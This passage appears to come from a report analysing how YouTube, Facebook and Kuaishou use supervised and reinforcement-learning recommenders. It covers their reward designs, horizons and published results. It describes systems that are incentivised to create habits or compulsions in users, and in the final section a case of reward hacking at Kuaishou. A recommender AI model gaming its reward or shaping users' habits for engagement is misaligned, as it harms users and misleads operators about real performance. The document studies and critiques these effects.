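A thought experiment with one user and a fixed stock of posts helps separate the harms in this section from those of long-horizon learning. Publishers cannot adapt, and the user has nobody to share posts with. Under supervised ranking, most of what went wrong at Facebook would disappear, including the parties' change of tone and the chains of reshares. But the false claim about the hospital would still rank above the baby photo, and the user would still see political posts they would rather not see.

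The problems of a reinforcement-learning system that maximises minutes over many visits depend much less on publishers adapting or users resharing. The two-video example had only one user, and the system still had the full incentive to form a habit. On a real social network, publishers would also adapt and users would reshare, so such a system could have both sets of problems.

The repairs differ for the same reason. Facebook could remove the downstream term or set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, but neither change would stop a planning system from increasing time spent by making use habitual. Shortening the horizon would not deter a Polish party that has learned that insults are effective. The table describes the two methods in their pure form, and a company that chooses its supervised rankings by their effect on engagement over several weeks partly fits the right-hand column.

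| | Supervised ranking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What is optimised | Accuracy of predicted reactions; the feed then sorts posts by a weighted sum of them | Total reward over time, such as minutes watched or return visits |
| Do effects on the user's future count? | No, though a downstream term can count other people's reactions | Yes, if the discount factor is above 0 and the reward covers later visits |
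| Where harm comes from | Weights that favour divisive posts, publishers who adapt, reshares that carry posts to others | A reward that can rise when the user changes, whether or not the change is good for them; on a social network, also publishers and reshares |
| Would it remain with one isolated user? | Partly: posts that the user reacts to but does not value | Yes: the incentive to form a habit needs only one user |
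| Which repair applies | Change the weights, drop the downstream term, limit reshares, add terms for accuracy, hostility or stated preferences | Put the user's own valuation of later visits into the reward, shorten the horizon, or remove the incentive to change the user |

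## YouTube: from watch time to reinforcement learning and satisfaction surveys

YouTube at first recommended the videos that would attract the most views, and later the ones that people would watch for longest. Its owner, Google, then introduced reinforcement learning, which credits a video for what the viewer does afterwards, and tested a reward that includes viewers' own ratings. Google's engineers described much of this work in papers, which give some idea of what the engineers counted as success and over what period they measured it.

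### From views to minutes

Before 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to generate views. A view takes only a click, so a video with a misleading thumbnail could earn as much credit as a good one. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even when viewers soon stopped watching (it mentioned "cleavage thumbnails"). YouTube said it would now suggest videos that increased the time people spent watching.

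Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) dates the switch to mid-March 2012 and reports that daily views fell about 20 per cent in one day, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. YouTube later made the same change to search, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. A YouTube employee told Digital Trends that some of the site's partners had been gaming the old system, and that the company feared users "might not come back".

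Video makers also adapted to the new measure. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both, because it was optimising for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. It wanted suggestions to increase watching "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". The company had this goal several years before its engineers published an RL system to pursue it.

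YouTube justified the new measure by saying that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that longer watching brings in more revenue. The first claim is reasonable for someone who used to abandon misleading videos after ten seconds, but much weaker for someone who already watches for three hours a night. Watch time alone cannot distinguish a new interest from a compulsion.

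### A ranker that predicts minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with one neural network to pick candidate videos and another to rank them. The ranking network estimated how long a user would watch each video, using a slightly modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen.

In an invented example of how the change works, YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a lurid thumbnail and gets 200 clicks, but viewers leave after 30 seconds. The other is a documentary that gets 50 clicks, and its viewers watch for 8 minutes. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are 200 to 800 (0.25) for the first video and 50 to 950 (0.05) for the documentary, so it ranks the lurid video first.

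The 2016 ranker instead weighted each clicked example by its watch time and gave each unclicked example a weight of 1, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains. The odds become 0.125 for the lurid video (100 minutes to 800 unclicked showings) and 0.42 for the documentary (400 minutes to 950), so the documentary now ranks first. As long as most people don't click, these odds are close to the average minutes watched per showing, which are 0.1 and 0.4 here.

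This was still supervised ranking. The documentary got credit only for its own eight minutes, not for what its viewers watched afterwards, so a video after which viewers stopped watching could receive the same score as one that started a long session.

### Learning from another system's logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reported that YouTube was using RL to generate candidates. A network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, which is the state. The policy uses this state to give each of millions of videos a probability of selection. The reward reflects "different user activities", which the paper does not specify, and is zero for a video that the user ignores.

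The training method, REINFORCE, is a policy gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected total reward. For each recommendation in the data, the adjustment is proportional to

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to video a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that video more probable, and R is the discounted reward from that moment on. A video followed by an hour of watching gets a bigger push than one followed by a minute.

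The formula assumes that the data come from the policy being trained. Google's data came from earlier versions of the policy and from other recommenders on the site, because the new policy could not act on live users while it was learning. If those systems often showed a video, it appears often in the logs, and the formula pushes the policy toward it many times whether or not the video merits it.

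Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy favours the worst ones, choosing item 1 with probability 10/55 and item 10 with probability 1/55. A learner that does not correct for this bias learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old probability. It picks items 5 and 6 most often and averages 5.5 points, the same as choosing at random.

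An importance weight corrects for this by dividing the new policy's probability of choosing an item by the old policy's. If the old system showed a video 2 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 6 per cent of the time, each logged showing counts three times. With these weights the simulated learner settles on item 10. YouTube's engineers had no record of the old probabilities, so they trained a second output of the network to estimate them.

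An exact correction would also multiply by the ratio for every later recommendation in the sequence. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024 and ten ratios of a half to less than a thousandth, so a few sequences would dominate the training. Chen and colleagues accepted a slight bias by using only the ratio for the current recommendation, which they capped at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, time spent watching fell by 0.52 per cent.

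This shortcut limits what the system can learn about influencing people, because it credits a video with whatever followed under the old system's recommendations. If a video increases watching only when the recommender follows it with a run of ever more extreme ones, and the old system rarely did that, the video gets too little credit. But a video that creates a habit gets full credit if the habit persists whatever the system shows next, as in the two-video example. A plan could also still emerge over several rounds, because each new version supplies logs for the next.

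*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) loosens it further, building on the same method but multiplying the ratios over several steps.

### Choosing a page of videos

YouTube shows many videos at once, but standard REINFORCE learns to choose the single best one. Chen and colleagues treat a page as K draws from the policy with duplicates removed. If a video has probability p on each draw, it appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. They also assume that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's return doesn't depend on the others shown with it.

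The engineers then train the system on the probability of appearing on the page instead of the probability of a single draw. By the chain rule, this multiplies each adjustment by the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^K with respect to p, which is K(1 − p)^(K−1). For K = 16 the factor takes these values:

| Probability on one draw (p) | Probability of appearing on the page | Factor, 16(1 − p)¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
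| Near 0 | Near 0 | About 16 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

When a good video's probability p is tiny, training pushes it up sixteen times as hard as before. At p = 0.1, the video is already likely to appear, and the push is about three times as hard as before. At p = 0.5, it is almost certain to appear, so training practically stops raising its probability and other good videos can gain some. In a second simulation, with two draws and items worth 10, 9 and 1, the standard method put almost all its probability on the best item. The new method split most of its probability between the best two, at roughly 60 to 40 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

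The engineers then tested their changes one after another on YouTube's users. The first change was to choose some videos partly at random, so that the logs would include videos the old policy rarely or never chose.

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Some random choice, with the resulting data used in training | +0.07% | not given |
| Importance weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
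| Top-K factor, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, a 0.85 per cent gain is about 30 seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the gains do not add up to a total, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The importance weights did, however, nearly triple the share of the system's candidates that came from outside the most frequently nominated videos.

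Chen and colleagues interpret these numbers generously. They took it as a sign of more enjoyment when people watched more videos in about the same total time, and as a better experience when people watched slightly fewer videos for longer. Both interpretations may be right, but the researchers did not ask users in these tests whether they were enjoying themselves more.

### Four to ten hours ahead

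The RL system added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video got credit for the extra time if it led someone to keep watching until bedtime, but not for bringing them back more often the following week. By contrast, Facebook and Kuaishou have systems that reward return visits directly.

This makes Russell's account of radicalisation a poor fit for the system that Chen and colleagues describe. Because the reward stops after ten hours, the system cannot learn that a video watched in January made a viewer more predictable in June. Someone's politics might still shift over months of watching, but the shift would be a side effect of recommending whatever keeps people watching over the next few hours.

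A ten-hour window is still long enough for the system to gain from forming some habits. In the two-video example, suppose a user opens YouTube at noon, after work and at ten in the evening. Showing V at all three visits produces 30 minutes of watch time. Showing A at noon produces 8 minutes, then an expected 12 at each of the next two visits even if the system goes back to V, which adds up to 32. Ignoring discounting within the day, the system would learn to show A. With only two visits in the window, both choices produce 20 minutes.

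The people choosing between versions of the system also considered a longer period than the reward covered. They tested versions for several days and judged them mainly by time spent watching, so the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues studied could occur.

Chen and colleagues didn't compare a longer horizon with a shorter one. Every version they tested used the same reward as its control, so the 0.85 per cent measures only the effect of the top-K factor. The RL system was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model made the final ranking. Even if the RL system had learned to propose habit-forming videos, the ranking model might not have shown them.

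### SlateQ and the value of a list

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested longer-term planning more directly, this time in the ranker for YouTube's homepage.Planning with whole lists is difficult because there are so many of them. Ten videos from a pool of 300 can form more than a billion billion different sets, and the system would need to learn the long-term value of each. SlateQ, the method that Ie and colleagues developed, avoids this with two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from the list, and the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The value of a list A in state s is then

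Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from that list and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. The system has to learn a long-term value only for each item. It can take the probabilities from a model that predicts clicks, which YouTube already had.

In a hypothetical example, a list contains a clickbait video worth 4 minutes in the long run and a documentary worth 40. The user picks the clickbait with probability 0.6, picks the documentary with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves, which counts as zero. The list is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 10.4 minutes. Suppose a tutorial worth 20 minutes, and as attractive as the documentary, replaces the clickbait. If the documentary and leaving remain as attractive as before, each of the three options has a probability of one third, and the list is worth 20 minutes. The clickbait had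 lowered the list's value mainly by drawing clicks away from the documentary.

The system learns each item's value from what a user watched and the next list it showed them. It moves the watched item's value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of that next list. The next list's value already includes an estimate of later rewards, so information about distant rewards can pass backwards one visit at a time.

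Ie and colleagues tried this on a small share of YouTube's users for three weeks. The control group had YouTube's existing ranker, which optimised immediate engagement. The new model used the same network structure and inputs, so the test is much better evidence about planning than the tests by Chen and colleagues. Users of the new ranker spent significantly more time engaged per session throughout the experiment. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

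The paper also doesn't specify the length of the horizon. The system counted rewards for up to "N days" and discounted them by the time between visits. A reward that arrives after time t is multiplied by γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale, but the paper gives no value for γ or c. With γ = 0.9 and c = one day, a visit a week later keeps 48 per cent of its value. With c = one hour, it keeps about 0.000002 per cent. The system would therefore have a real incentive to form weekly habits with the first setting but practically none with the second.

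Ie and colleagues remark in a footnote that long-term value in their setting reflects engagement and "hence reflects some form of user satisfaction". In one of their simulations, which scored the quality of items separately, SlateQ's planning produced 2 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted ranker and a higher average quality of recommendations. But whether engagement and quality rise together in a simulation depends on how its designers make users respond to poor content. Ie and colleagues reported no separate measure of quality or satisfaction for the live test.

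### Putting satisfaction into the reward

Some Google researchers considered engagement an insufficient measure of satisfaction. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) analysed more than two million interactions for which users had rated an item from one to five. People who had watched the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently. The paper describes its test site only as a large commercial platform, but the site was probably YouTube, because the work builds directly on the YouTube system and most of the authors worked at Google.

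Ratings are too scarce to serve as a reward on their own. The platform asks people to rate a sample of items they recently watched, and about 2 per cent respond. Only one in thousands of recorded interactions has a rating. The researchers therefore added a second output to the recommender's network to predict the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars, and multiplied the engagement reward by this prediction.

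Multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A 20-minute video with a 70 per cent chance of satisfying the user scores 14 this way, while a 10-minute video with a 90 per cent chance scores 9, so the longer video still gets the higher reward. The version that worked best set the reward to zero whenever the predicted probability was below 75 per cent. The longer video then scores 0 and the shorter one still scores 9.

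Christakopoulou and colleagues compared this system with one that had an engagement-only reward, on a fixed set of users for over a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Engagement that a model classed as satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement that a model classed as unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
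| Dismissals of a recommendation | −3.03% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look because they come from another model that predicts survey answers. That model was separate from the one in the reward, but the two could share errors if people's survey answers were misleading. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because they record what users did, and the researchers had not trained the satisfaction model on them. All of them improved slightly, mostly through a reduction in bad experiences. The paper does not report whether total watch time changed.

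### Who answers, and when

Because 98 per cent of people did not respond, the ratings might come from an unusual group. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most answers were positive, and suggested that people may be more likely to rate things they loved. Google had already studied this problem in a large industrial system trained on survey answers, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*.

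Suppose that 10,000 people watch a video and 6,000 are satisfied. If 3 per cent of the satisfied viewers respond to the survey and 1 per cent of the others do, it collects 180 good ratings and 40 bad ones. The response rate is 2.2 per cent, which is close to the real one. But 82 per cent of the answers are positive, although only 60 per cent of viewers were satisfied. A model trained on these answers would put the video above the 0.75 threshold.

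The researchers gave bad ratings three to five times more weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual mix of answers. This keeps the model from predicting that every video is satisfying, but it cannot correct for people who never answered. If non-response inflated every video's rating equally, the order of the videos would stay the same and only the threshold would be wrong. Non-response that varies with the situation would distort the results more. Someone half asleep at two in the morning may be especially likely to skip the survey, and that person's viewing is the most important to include in a measure of compulsive use. The comparison between the two groups of users is less vulnerable to this problem, provided that both groups were equally likely to respond in the same situations.

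Even with a perfect response rate, the survey measures satisfaction with only one item at a time. A person may enjoy each of thirty clips and still regret spending the evening watching them. The feed may also have changed what satisfies them. If a year of recommendations has made someone interested in celebrity feuds, their five-star rating for the latest feud is honest, but it reflects an interest the recommender helped create.

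The two-video example can include this kind of satisfaction reward. Suppose casual users have an 80 per cent chance of being satisfied with either video, so that a visit with V earns 10 × 0.8 = 8 points and one with A earns 6.4. If habitual users have a 90 per cent chance of being satisfied, each of their 20-minute visits earns 18. With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing A is worth about 139 points and always showing V is worth 80. If habitual users have only a 70 per cent chance, their visits fall below the threshold and earn nothing, and always showing A is worth about 23. The system therefore has much the same incentive to create a compulsion as before, unless compulsive users give bad ratings to the individual videos they watch.

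A better test would be to ask people some weeks later whether they were glad they had spent the time watching, or to offer them a way to limit that time and see who accepts. These responses would be even scarcer than ratings of individual videos, and it would be harder to tell which recommendation led to them.

### What is public about YouTube today

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same live results as the 2022 version of the paper, so it is not evidence of a newer system. Google's researchers first presented the work at a workshop in 2021, which makes the experiment at least five years old.

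Survey answers are still hard to use as rewards across the field. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that most methods still rely on behaviour as a proxy for satisfaction, on strong causal assumptions, or on training with past data. It says that aligning rare survey answers with abundant behavioural data is particularly hard in systems that keep learning while people use them.

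These papers show that Google ran an RL candidate generator in production on YouTube, tested a planning ranker on the YouTube homepage, and probably tested a satisfaction reward there too. They do not establish the current reward, its horizon, or how many of the videos people see come from an RL system. A Los Angeles verdict has since gone against YouTube in a case about compulsive use, but a finding that a user was harmed does not require that the system planned the harm.

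### Do recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

Researchers outside Google have mostly studied whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extreme political content, which they can investigate without access to its code. For *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys of 1,181 Americans with records of their browsing in 2020. A small group who had already expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment watched most of the extremist content, and most of the content from "alternative" channels, which are less extreme but can lead viewers to extremist ones. Many in this group subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe.

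This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube routinely leads ordinary viewers from cooking videos to white nationalism. It is weaker evidence about how the resentful viewers became resentful, because some had used YouTube for years before the researchers began recording. A subscription in 2020 may have started with a recommendation in 2016.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the recommender's choices from the user's in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. Their bots first watched the same videos as real users, so that YouTube would treat them as having the same tastes. Some bots then kept copying the real users, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the difference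 was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, although the homepage adjusted more slowly.

A bot has no opinions to change, so this method cannot measure how a recommendation affects a person. But it can detect one sign of a policy that has learned to increase its reward by making moderates extreme, because such a policy would have to show moderates extreme videos, and the bots would receive them. The results count against that version of Russell's claim, at least for the period after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. They don't count against the possibility that a policy builds habits with football highlights or make-up tutorials, because the researchers measured partisanship, not how long a real viewer would have stayed.

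*Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to politically slanted recommendations. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube, used real YouTube videos, and made the recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations had limited effects on people's opinions about policy, even when the slant was strong.

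The experiments make a large immediate effect unlikely, but a long-horizon system could exploit a much smaller one. Even if all 9,000 people had taken part in a single test with two equal groups and one yes-or-no question, the margin of error would have been about two percentage points. If a slanted session changed the mind of one viewer in a hundred, the researchers would probably have missed it. A company with hundreds of millions of users might detect it, and the effect could accumulate over hundreds of sessions. Whether it does is unknown, since people may also tire of the material or change their minds back.

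The three studies also don't compare a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. Even if YouTube's recommendations moderate what people watch, as the bot experiments suggest, a planning component could be making those recommendations slightly more or less extreme than they would otherwise be. Finding out would require randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or short-sighted ranker, then comparing what they watched, what they believed and whether they wanted to watch less. Google did the first part of that experiment when it tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage for three weeks, and it reported engagement as the outcome.

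## Facebook notifications and Kuaishou: rewarding return visits

The RL system Google described for YouTube counted what a viewer did over the next 4 to 10 hours. Facebook and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, have used RL to influence whether people come back, often after a longer gap. Kuaishou's engineers treat a return visit as a sign of satisfaction. But people also return out of habit or because they got a notification, and a reward that counts visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

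### Deciding whether to send a notification

Facebook sends push notifications to people's phones about replies to their posts, news from friends and activity in groups they have joined. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company began using RL to decide which of these to send. Horizon is the platform Facebook's engineers built to train RL systems on the company's own data.

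Facebook had previously filtered notifications with supervised learning. Its models predicted how likely a user was to click and how likely a meaningful interaction was to follow, and the filter used a score that combined the two predictions. This score did not capture effects that appeared long after the decision. It also did not account for what would have happened without the notification. For example, someone who opens Facebook every morning might have seen the news anyway.

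The RL system considers a person's notifications one at a time. Its state is a set of features of the person and the candidate notification, and its two actions are to send and to drop. The reward gives credit for interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the long-term value of each action, and the system sends the notification if

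sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the more there is to gain from sending.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a daily visitor has a 30 per cent chance of clicking a notification and a lapsed visitor has 10 per cent. The supervised filter would favour the daily visitor. But the daily visitor will be active anyway, so Q(drop) is 50 and Q(send) is only 50.2, while the lapsed visitor's values are 5 and 6. Applying the sigmoid to the difference gives 0.55 for the daily visitor and 0.73 for the lapsed one, so with a threshold of 0.6 the system notifies only the lapsed visitor. This spares the daily visitor an interruption, but it also directs notifications at people who would otherwise have stayed away. Some of them had forgotten about Facebook, and others may have been trying to use it less.

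Facebook's engineers adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the mix of sends and drops close to the old system's, so any gain came mostly from choosing different recipients and moments. The RL system did about as well as the old one at first, then better as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report that activity and meaningful interactions improved significantly for certain types of notification, where the RL system replaced the supervised one. They don't give the size of the improvement, the discount factor or the penalty. The penalty was meant to control the number of notifications, and they don't say that they based it on how much people minded being interrupted.

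A second system decides whether to notify people who manage Facebook pages. Supervised models had made these people more active but somewhat lowered the quality of notifications, such as their click rate. The RL version trained on several weeks of data to find the managers who would stay active over the long term if notified. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering notification quality.

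Horizon also includes a tool for checking whether a problem suits RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that RL adds nothing to a supervised score if no feature of the present state helps to predict the next state. The tool also checks for at least one feature that predicts reward and that the system's actions can change. For notifications, this feature might be harmless, such as whether a person has already heard about a friend's post, or it might be how often they check their phone. The condition that makes RL worth using here is therefore nearly the same as the one that gives a system an incentive to change its users.

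### The time until the next visit

Kuaishou applied RL to video recommendation. Ordinary ranking models score one video or one list at a time, but a person may decide whether to come back after watching dozens of videos, and it is unclear how much each contributed to that decision. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) compares this problem to Go, where it is hard to say which moves led to the result.

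Companies often measure retention as the share of users who return the next day. The Kuaishou researchers instead trained their system on the time between a user's last request for videos in one session and the first request in the next. This measure distinguishes someone who returns after two hours from someone who returns after twenty, and it gives the system a signal each time a user returns.

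The RL policy does not pick videos directly. Kuaishou already had eight models that predict how a user will react to a video, for example how long they will watch and whether they will like it, comment or follow its maker. At each request the policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. Facebook's staff set comparable weights by hand, but Kuaishou's policy can change them for each person at each request. It tries to minimise

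T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95, which worked better in Kuaishou's system than other values.

The researchers give every request in a session a reward of zero except the last, whose reward is the whole gap. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total of future gaps from any point in a session. As in SlateQ, information about a late return passes back step by step to earlier choices.

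The researchers apply the discount of 0.95 only between sessions, not between requests in the same session. A gap ten sessions ahead therefore counts for 0.60 of its length. If they had applied the discount at every request, and each session had 20 requests, the same gap would count for about 0.00004 of its length. The policy's horizon is roughly 20 sessions, which is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and almost three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. This is much longer than the horizon Google described for YouTube.

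The objective rewards opening the app more often, even if total viewing time stays the same. In an invented example, one person watches for an hour every evening, leaving a gap of 23 hours, and the discounted sum is 23 / 0.05 = 460. Another person also watches for an hour a day, but in two half-hour sessions, with gaps of 1 hour and 22 hours. The second person's sum is about 225, which is roughly twice as good because lower sums are better. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the gaps is equivalent to making people open the app more frequently, which they regard as an improvement in retention.

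### Delay, noise and bias

Return times are a poor training signal, partly because they usually arrive hours later, and sometimes days later, when the policy has already changed. So that the policy could learn in the meantime, the researchers added an immediate reward for watch time and interactions and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A separate critic estimates these rewards, and the policy gives it the same weight as the critic that estimates return time. The researchers also limited the influence of training data that the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

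Events outside the app also affect when people return, so the researchers divide each gap between visits by its predicted length. They find a cut-off that 60 per cent of gaps fall below, and use a model to predict the chance that a particular gap will be shorter than that. The predicted length is the cut-off multiplied by the chance of exceeding it, which gives a lower bound on the expected gap.

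Suppose the cut-off is 20 hours. A user with a 75 per cent chance of returning within that time has a predicted gap of 0.25 × 20 = 5 hours, and one with a 20 per cent chance has a predicted gap of 0.8 × 20 = 16 hours. If both return after 10 hours, the first scores 10/5 = 2 and the second 10/16 = 0.625, where lower is better. The researchers cap the score at 3 so that a long absence, such as a holiday, does not dominate training. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users, because very active users return quickly whatever they see.

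Dividing by a prediction was meant to reduce noise, but it may also weaken the formula's incentive to create habits, an effect that Cai and colleagues do not discuss. If the second user forms a habit and begins returning after 5 hours, the model may learn to predict 5 hours. The score would then go back to 1, the same as for a 16-hour gap before the habit formed. The system would therefore gain from creating a habit only until the prediction adjusted.

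### What changed on Kuaishou

The researchers first compared horizons in a simulator built from public Kuaishou-style short-video data. With a stripped-down version of the system, simulated users returned after an average of 1.961 days when the discount factor was 0.9 and 2.001 days when it was 0. The full system reduced the average to 1.892 days. The longer horizon therefore brought users back sooner, but the simulator's designers decided how those users respond.

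On the app itself, they randomly divided users between the RL system and a standard method of searching for good ranking weights. They followed the results for more than 100 days:

| Measure | Change with RL |
|---|---|
| How often people opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Users returning the next day | +0.053% |
| Users returning after seven days | +0.063% |

With the first of these gains, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 22 days. Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01 per cent change in retention is statistically significant on a short-video platform. Kuaishou put the system into full use.

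The gains grew slowly for 80 days and sharply for the next 20. The researchers attribute this to continued training, but users may also have changed over those months. Switching both groups to the same recommender afterwards could test this. If people from the RL group still opened the app more often, they had changed. The test wouldn't show whether the change was good, since both the compulsion and the new interest in the two-video example would persist after the switch.

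The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead. The RL system adapted its weights to each person and moment, and it might have beaten the standard method for that reason alone.

### Watch time with floors on other signals

Kuaishou's researchers also designed a system that maximises watch time without letting other signals fall too far. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, state the problem as follows, where V₁ is total discounted watch time and each other V is the discounted total of another signal, such as shares:

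maximise V₁, subject to Vᵢ ≥ Cᵢ for every other signal i

Each C is the minimum allowed value for one of the other signals, such as likes. Every video produces some watch time, whereas dozens may pass without a like, so watch time would dominate a weighted sum of the signals. The researchers therefore give each signal its own critic and train in two stages. They first train a policy for the other signals alone, then train a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. A single number controls how close it must stay.

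The final method therefore never checks whether a signal has fallen below its floor. It only discourages choices that the interaction policy would be unlikely to make. In a live test on a popular short-video platform, the researchers compared three RL methods with the platform's usual supervised ranker:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals added together | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
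| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method increased watch time the most and kept most of the gain in shares. Comments fell under all three methods, which the researchers attributed to a natural trade-off with watch time. But by their rule of thumb, a change in interactions is significant only if it reaches 1 per cent, so the two-stage method's fall in comments could be chance. The results come from a single day. The reward stops when a user leaves the app, so the system isn't directly rewarded for bringing people back.

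The floors here applied to sharing, downloading and commenting. They would be a natural way to protect users if one applied to something users care about. In offline tests, the researchers also had data on a "hate" signal. Compared with a copy of the original recommender, one rival method cut this signal by 57 per cent but lost 7.4 per cent of watch time. The researchers rejected that outcome because watch time was the main goal. Their own method cut hate by 19 per cent and raised watch time by 2.2 per cent. That was better for both users and the platform than the original, but it leaves open how much watch time a platform should give up to show fewer unwelcome videos.

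### OneRec and its learned reward

Kuaishou has since moved part of its traffic to a new recommender. The company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that replaces the usual sequence of candidate generation and ranking. The model represents each video by three codes, from general to specific, and generates the codes of the next video much as a language model generates words. Training on past recommendations alone would only teach it to imitate the old system, so the engineers also use RL.

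The main part of the reward is the P-Score, the output of a network trained on clicks, likes, comments, long views and other reactions. It replaces a fixed weighted sum with a score that depends on the user. Engineers still choose how much each reaction counts, but they now do so when training the network.

Another part of the reward is for valid outputs, meaning combinations of codes that correspond to a video. After RL training, more than half of the model's outputs were invalid. Rewarding valid ones raised their share to 95 per cent.

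The last part covers whatever else the company wants. OneRec tended to show more videos from content farms, which repost and recut other people's clips. When these videos exceeded a chosen share of recommendations, the engineers multiplied the videos' P-Scores by a number below 1. This reduced exposure to them by 9.59 per cent while watch time stayed stable. As with the angry reaction on Facebook, the company removed some unwanted material with little loss of engagement once it had decided to look for it.

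To update the model, the engineers generate a batch of candidate videos for a user, usually several hundred, and score each one. A video's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the batch average. If four videos score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last video more probable and the others less so. Limits on the ratio of new to old probabilities keep any one update from changing them too much. OneRec adds a stricter limit for videos with negative advantages because they otherwise made training unstable.

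This update includes no rewards from later videos or visits. OneRec uses RL to find videos with high scores, but it is myopic in the sense that matters for habit formation. Its horizon is shorter than that of the 2023 retention policy, so it is less like the planning system in the two-video example than that policy was. Kuaishou still judges each version partly by retention, using a measure called seven-day lifetime, so the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues studied could still occur.

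### Reward hacking at Kuaishou

The OneRec Team reports what it calls slight reward hacking. In one test, the only reward was the predicted chance that a user would view a video. Letting the model learn from its own current outputs, instead of those of an earlier version, raised this prediction by 5.61 per cent but time spent in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The team blames an imperfect definition of the reward.

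RL with the same reward also reduced the number of videos people viewed. Before RL, people using one version of OneRec viewed 12.75 per cent fewer videos than people using the old recommender. After RL, they viewed 15.06 per cent fewer, although they spent more time watching. The engineers note that more watch time does not necessarily mean better recommendations. With the P-Score as the reward, RL increased both watch time and the number of videos viewed.

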